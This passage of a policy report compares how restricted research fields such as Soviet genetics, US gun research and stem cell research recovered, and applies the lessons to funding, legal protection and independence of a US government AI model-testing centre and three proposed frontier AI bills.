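|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
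| 6 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| 13 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 15 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 21.7 |

The field returns to 20 researchers in the 16th year after the 15-year ban ends, so it is below strength for about three decades. Shortening the ban to five years leaves nearly three times as many researchers at reopening, but recovery from that point is only one year faster. In both versions, the recovery time depends mostly on how long training takes and how many people start each year.

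The model probably understates the harm of long bans, because its training capacity is fixed at three people a year, however few teachers a field has. By the sixth year after reopening, 18 trainees would need supervision. About six experienced researchers would remain after the five-year ban, or one for every three trainees, compared with two after the 15-year ban, or one for every eight. After the longer ban, many trainees would learn badly or go elsewhere, and recovery would really take longer than 16 years.

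A field can avoid much of this delay if it can hire people trained elsewhere. The farm research agencies could do so because universities and other employers had kept training economists. Soviet universities had no such supply of geneticists in 1964.

### Why some fields recovered faster

Seven cases are too few to separate the possible explanations statistically, and several of the conditions that slow recovery occurred together in the Soviet Union. But the cases still provide evidence for some explanations and against others.

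The length of a restriction explains little by itself. The Dickey Amendment is still in force after 30 years, yet by 2018 gun research had about twice its 1996 share of publications. The farm agencies' move took effect within months of the choice of Kansas City and caused them to lose more than half of their staff. Similarly, the funding-gap study found that longer gaps did no more harm than shorter ones, although all of those gaps were short compared with the restrictions in the other cases.

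The breadth of a restriction seems to matter more, because people who cannot continue their own work need a related field to move into. Soviet officials closed genetics in universities and research institutes at the same time and then attacked neighbouring branches of biology, which left physics as the main refuge. Bush's rule restricted only federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. In 1996 the CDC's injury centre kept its full budget, so gun researchers there could study other injuries.

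Specialists who lose their jobs in the recent cuts to American health agencies have fewer places to go, and are unlikely to find similar work at another of these agencies. In February 2026 the CDC's workforce was 26.7% smaller than in September 2024, and the Food and Drug Administration's was 21.6% smaller, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. The number of federal food inspectors fell from 1,035 to 473.

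The best-supported explanation for why some fields recovered faster than others is that they had more than one funder. Stem cell scientists found other money within about three years and recovered quickly, while gun researchers waited much longer for large private grants. Similarly, in the NIH study, a delay did no measurable harm to laboratories that had a second grant. That study is better evidence than the contrast between the two fields because it had a comparison group, whereas stem cell research promised cures and might have recovered quickly anyway.

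Research abroad preserves knowledge better than it preserves a country's capacity to do research. Western geneticists kept working throughout the Soviet ban, so Soviet scientists could eventually read about the structure of DNA, but they still had to train people to use that knowledge. Foreign research helps most when scientists from the restricted country can take part in it, as American stem cell scientists did through joint papers with colleagues in Britain and elsewhere. It helps least when the question is local, such as whether a law in Ohio reduces shootings.

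Surviving teachers shorten a recovery, but only if they can reach students. Some Soviet geneticists could still teach, but Lysenko's followers held the permanent posts in many agricultural colleges. The model leaves out this obstacle because it assumes that newcomers join a field with no one already in it. American gun research may have had a milder form of this problem, since only about a third of the founders' trainees went on to train anyone.

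A later government can repair all these other losses with money and time, but it cannot replace missing data. Recovery therefore depends on whether someone kept collecting and storing records during the restriction. The dose records of Hanford workers survived the dispute over Thomas Mancuso's contract, so later researchers could still use them. The gap in Canada's 2011 census data, by contrast, is permanent.

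## Which safeguards worked, and how they apply to AI risk research

Several safeguards limited the damage in the seven cases or sped up recovery, but each protected only part of what research needs. For example, a law could keep an office open but not prevent it from losing staff, and a second funder could keep scientists working but not make officials publish the scientists' findings.

### Laws, budgets and the rights of staff

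The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, but the office closed in 1995 because Congress stopped funding it. A founding statute protects an agency better from a president than from Congress, because a president cannot repeal it. CAISI has no founding statute, so the commerce secretary was able to change its name and mission in 2025 without asking Congress.

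Laws can also protect particular kinds of work. When the Economic Research Service lost much of its staff in 2019, it kept producing the farm outlooks that the law required, while the number of longer studies fell. A law requiring CAISSI to publish an assessment of every major model, and listing the grounds for withholding details, would therefore protect public knowledge better than a law that only established the centre. But managers short of staff would drop whatever the law did not require, probably starting with early research on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

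Reserving money for a purpose stops officials from spending it on something else, but it does not make them hire anyone. Congress funded the CDC's injury centre in 2026, but the centre still lacked the staff to use the money. Multi-year funding can also outlast a change of government, as California's ten-year stem cell bonds did. CAISI has neither protection. Its 2026 appropriation was "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line. The injury centre's experience suggests that Congress would also have to set a minimum number of staff.

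In Canada, scientists felt much freer to discuss their research after their contracts included clauses on their right to speak, but only slightly safer reporting a danger. Similar clauses would let CAISSI's staff explain assessments that the centre had already published. They would not have prevented the reported halt of June 2026, because officials stopped the reports themselves. Whistleblower laws could cover some of what such clauses miss, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026. The section would protect AI company employees who report a breach of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal.

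Reorganizing an agency that both promotes and studies a technology helps only if the researchers end up outside the part that promotes it. The 1974 law that split the Atomic Energy Commission left the worker health studies with the promoters of nuclear power. The June draft would similarly take CAISSI out of NIST, a measurement agency, but keep it in the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint its director. The testers would gain status but lose the scientific managers who now stand between them and the secretary. Testers at GAO would be more independent because it answers to Congress, but GAO has no agreements with companies to test unreleased models.

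### Second funders, shelter and copies of data

A second source of money is the safeguard with the strongest evidence. It helped stem cell scientists and NIH laboratories whose grant renewals came late. CAISI has an annual appropriation and a loan that ends at the end of 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests that other agencies could pay the centre to evaluate models for them, and that Congress could create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The president also controls the other agencies, so their money would not protect the centre from a presidential order. A foundation's money might, but some of it could come from companies whose models the centre tests.

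Soviet physicists could shelter geneticists because the state needed nuclear weapons. By the same logic, the safest places for American AI testers to work would be the Energy Department's weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency. Testers there would keep their skills and equipment, but the public would learn little from their work. Universities are more open but often lack computing power. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to write the National AI Research Resource into law. The resource provides academics with shared computing and data. If Congress passes and funds the measure, some public research could continue even if CAISSI closed.

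Foreign partners help least with local questions, such as the effect of an American gun law. They can help more with AI, because British tests of a model are also useful in the US, where the model behaves the same way. But British testers need American companies' permission to study unreleased models, and the US government can override that permission. Bullock writes that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. A similar order could shut out UK AISI unless it exempted allied testers.

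Stored records outlasted the dispute over the Hanford workers, but copies protect data only if someone makes them before the restriction. A second institution could cheaply store CAISSI's test questions, scoring programs and transcripts. It would have to keep many of the questions private, because a company may train its next model on anything published, including the answers. It could not easily store the models, because they belong to the companies. When a company withdraws an old model, outsiders can no longer repeat a test on it.

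### How AI differs from the earlier fields

AI testers can often double their pay by moving to the industry they study, which government scientists in most of the earlier cases could not do. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and that this required money. Short tours would make rebuilding easier, because companies would keep training people the government could later hire. But staff would regularly leave with their tacit knowledge, and many testers would have a past or future employer among the companies they tested.

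Thomas Mancuso's situation is a closer precedent for dependence on companies for access, since he needed the Atomic Energy Commission's records to study its workers. Such dependence is unusual among safety agencies. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and share the results with the public. Those researchers can buy cars from a dealer, whereas CAISSI has no way to buy an unreleased model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that companies' voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A founding statute and a large budget would not change that limit without a legal right of access.

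Computing would be a small part of the cost of testing advanced AI models. IFP's largest budget for CAISSI, $84 million a year, implies less than $6 million for computing. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an estimate that a testing cluster would need 128 to 512 specialised chips, at most about 3% of the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1, a large model from 2024. Security would cost more because some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a government computer that held them would be a target for foreign spies. The memo estimates that setting up an enlarged centre would cost $155–275 million, more than a year's running costs, and says planning for the secure facility must start early because it would take a long time to build.

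Secrecy may also be harder to work around in AI research than it was in nuclear research. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold its accident study, but university physicists could have made a rough estimate of their own. With AI, outside researchers may lack both the model and the classified knowledge needed to judge the model's answers. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* acknowledges that government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When officials withhold a finding based on such knowledge, outside researchers are less likely to find and publish it themselves.

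Finally, test methods can go out of date within months. A test stops being informative when every new model passes it. On the scale on which CAISSI and UK AISI placed Kimi K3, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. Suppose one model solves half the tasks in a test. A model 800 points stronger would solve about 99%, and one 1,200 points stronger would solve 99.9%. On a 50-task test, the two stronger models would both get full marks more often than not, and their scores would then not show that one was far more capable.

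IFP is more optimistic, saying that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That is plausible for some tests. An old test can still show when a freely downloadable model reaches a level that worried officials a year earlier, and a study of whether AI helps amateurs with laboratory work does not depend on a fixed list of questions. But the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the bills discussed below, would require officials to revoke a private tester's licence if new technology made the tester's methods obsolete.

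### Whether rapid change makes a pause more harmful

If methods go out of date so quickly, a pause in public research might matter less than it did in genetics. Experience testing the chatbots of 2023 is of limited use for testing the AI agents of 2026, so the knowledge of a team that dispersed in 2023 would have lost most of its value by now anyway. A new team could start with current methods and recruit from companies that had kept working during the pause.

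The opposing argument is that a government needs current knowledge to make decisions, and a team that pauses its work while the field changes quickly will have almost none. Bullock argues that the government cannot build the expertise to regulate AI in days or even months, so it should start before an emergency.

A simple model with invented numbers shows that both arguments can be right. Suppose that a team learns a fixed amount each year and that a fixed share of what it knows goes out of date:

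next year's knowledge = (1 − share that goes out of date) × this year's knowledge + new learning

Before the pause, learning exactly replaces the knowledge that goes out of date. Learning then stops for two years and resumes at the old rate. The table shows how far knowledge is below its usual level in a fast field, where half of it goes out of date each year, and in a slow field, where 5% does.

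| | Fast field | Slow field |
|---|---|---|
| End of the two-year pause | 75% below | 10% below |
| One year later | 38% below | 9% below |
| Three years later | 9% below | 8% below |
| Five years later | 2% below | 8% below |

The fast field loses far more during the pause but has almost fully recovered five years later, while the slow field has barely begun to recover. A pause in AI research would therefore do most of its harm in the first few years.

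UK AISI found that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best American models in cyber ability. Testing a new American model can therefore give hospitals and software companies about half a year's notice of what models that anyone can download will be able to do. If testing stopped for a year, those models could be released before hospitals and companies were warned.

The model also assumes that learning resumes at once at the old rate. The American farm agencies could hire replacements quickly, but AI testers also need security clearances, access agreements and secure computers. These take time to arrange and, unlike test questions, remain useful when the technology changes. On balance, rapid change probably makes a pause more harmful, and the most valuable safeguards are those that prevent even a short one.

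### What it would cost to expand the US centre

Congress gave CAISSI's predecessors $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop. The table compares this with later proposals.

| Source | Money per year |
|---|---|
| Congress, 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| H.R. 9363, the House bill to put the centre in law | $20 million |
| IFP, "limited" centre | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
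| Federation of American Scientists' memo | $67–155 million, plus setup |
| IFP, "equipped" centre | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | $100 million |

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and $20 million for fewer than 60, with nothing left for computing. The limited centre IFP describes could run basic tests of American and foreign models for weapons-related abilities, hacking, propaganda and hidden backdoors. The equipped centre would test more models more often and work more closely with the intelligence agencies.

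The $100 million figure is a round number, and its main supporter, Jay Obernolte, has said it is not yet possible to know the right amount. Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. He offered an amendment to raise the bill's funding from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because of this uncertainty. Roll Call reports that he also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

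The other estimates come from groups that want a bigger centre, and they depend largely on those groups' assumptions about staffing. IFP took advice from organisations that do this kind of testing, and its budget for the equipped version is close to what Britain spends. IFP also claims that the United States would spend $850 million if it matched Britain's share of total government spending. That claim is much weaker, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country. The memo's upper estimate is more than twice its lower one, which better reflects the uncertainty. But H.R. 9363 would give the centre less than even IFP's limited version needs.

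H.R. 9363 would also authorise funding for 2027 to 2032 without providing it, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The statute would make the centre harder for a president to close, but a later Congress could close it by voting no money, as Congress did with OTA. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the full House.

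### The three frontier AI bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three broader bills on the most advanced models. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked with Obernolte on the Great American AI Act, is sponsoring a revised FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, and the table is based on that comparison.

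| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator set up by law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator outside the Commerce Department | No | No | No |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside companies |
| Government power over models | Can block dangerous ones | Must approve each before release | Can block those it finds too dangerous |
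| Stronger state laws remain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three would therefore provide a legal foundation but leave testing in the department that promotes AI. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so states could still demand information from companies if federal officials lost interest. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, makes this argument for the earlier June draft, which would have let state attorneys general receive companies' confidential safety reports so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

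The SAFE AI Act would do most for public research capacity, because government staff would test models themselves and no longer need a company's consent. It would also let CAISSI limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum standard with civil penalties for violations. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than many test methods last.

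The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would spread testing among private organisations, so a president could not stop it all by dismissing one team. But the government would still decide who may test. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license the testers and could revoke their licences. The text requires testers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but it does less to address political pressure. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the act would require GAO to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry. A similar review could cover their independence from the government.

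The bills deal mainly with companies' power to refuse access rather than politicians' power to silence testers, and nothing in the table would have prevented the reported halt to public reports in June 2026. Politicians have more reason to control a regulator that can block a valuable product than a research centre that can only advise, so the SAFE AI Act needs rules on publication and on dismissing the centre's director more than the other bills do.

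These bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Whether elected governments should decide

Taxpayers fund this research, and they elect governments partly to decide how to spend their money. A president who believes that AI testing harms American companies may have campaigned on that view and won. If researchers could protect their budgets from later governments, voters would lose a power they should have, and money would never move from existing fields to new ones. Bush's stem cell rule is an example of voters' control working, because they knew about the rule and a later president lifted it.

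This argument is strong when a government openly decides what to fund. It is much weaker when officials hide results, because voters cannot judge a policy on reactors or AI models if the government withholds what it knows about their dangers. Some secrecy is justified, such as about how to make a weapon, but elected officials have no more right than anyone else to change test results.

The objection also depends on treating "the government" as one body, but Congress is elected too. In 2026 Congress funded the CDC's injury centre while the administration kept many of the centre's staff from working. A safeguard that makes the administration carry out a spending law enforces a democratic decision, and future Congresses can still repeal that law by voting in public.

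### The risk of protecting bad research

Safeguards can protect poor or partisan work as well as good work. Lysenko, whom Stalin and Khrushchev shielded from criticism, is the extreme example. Mancuso's contract is a milder one, since Congress's auditors thought officials should have acted sooner on their doubts about him. An AI testing centre could also become partisan if most of its staff came from one company, or one school of thought about AI risk, because they might choose tests that supported what they already believed.

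Outside review is a better remedy than political control because reviewers can examine methods whether or not they like the results. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that Congress authorise an enlarged centre for five years, with a GAO review after three and a separate National Academies study of its scientific quality. A fixed term makes Congress look at the evidence, but it also lets opponents close the centre by doing nothing. The memo's proposal to eventually make the core functions permanent would reduce that danger. Publishing methods and results would also help. Anthropic and CAISSI published separate findings on GLM-5.3, which let readers compare them.

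### Whether private testers are enough

Companies have the models, the computers and most of the experts, and they already test their own products. Universities and non-profit groups test models too. Even IFP, which wants a larger CAISSI, says that much of the research on backdoors and resistance to attack can happen outside government, and that industry already excels at measuring general ability. Trahan's office argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". If private organisations did the work well, political interference with one small government centre would matter much less.

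Auditors' incentives are the main problem. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and each company will pay its own auditor. Bullock expects such a system to reward the auditors who cause their customers the least trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they have chosen. That is true of most of the evidence but not all of it, since UK AISI has found weaknesses that companies then disclosed. The proposal would set up a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they no longer depend on the companies they judge.

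There are also still too few qualified private testers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must provide the testing first, because no independent market for it exists, and could hand some of it over later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on evaluation methods that nobody has developed. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has nevertheless given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

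Private testers could take over much of the routine measurement of what AI models can do. They would be a poor substitute for government in tests that need classified knowledge of weapons, and in public comparisons of rival companies' models, which the companies have little reason to pay for.
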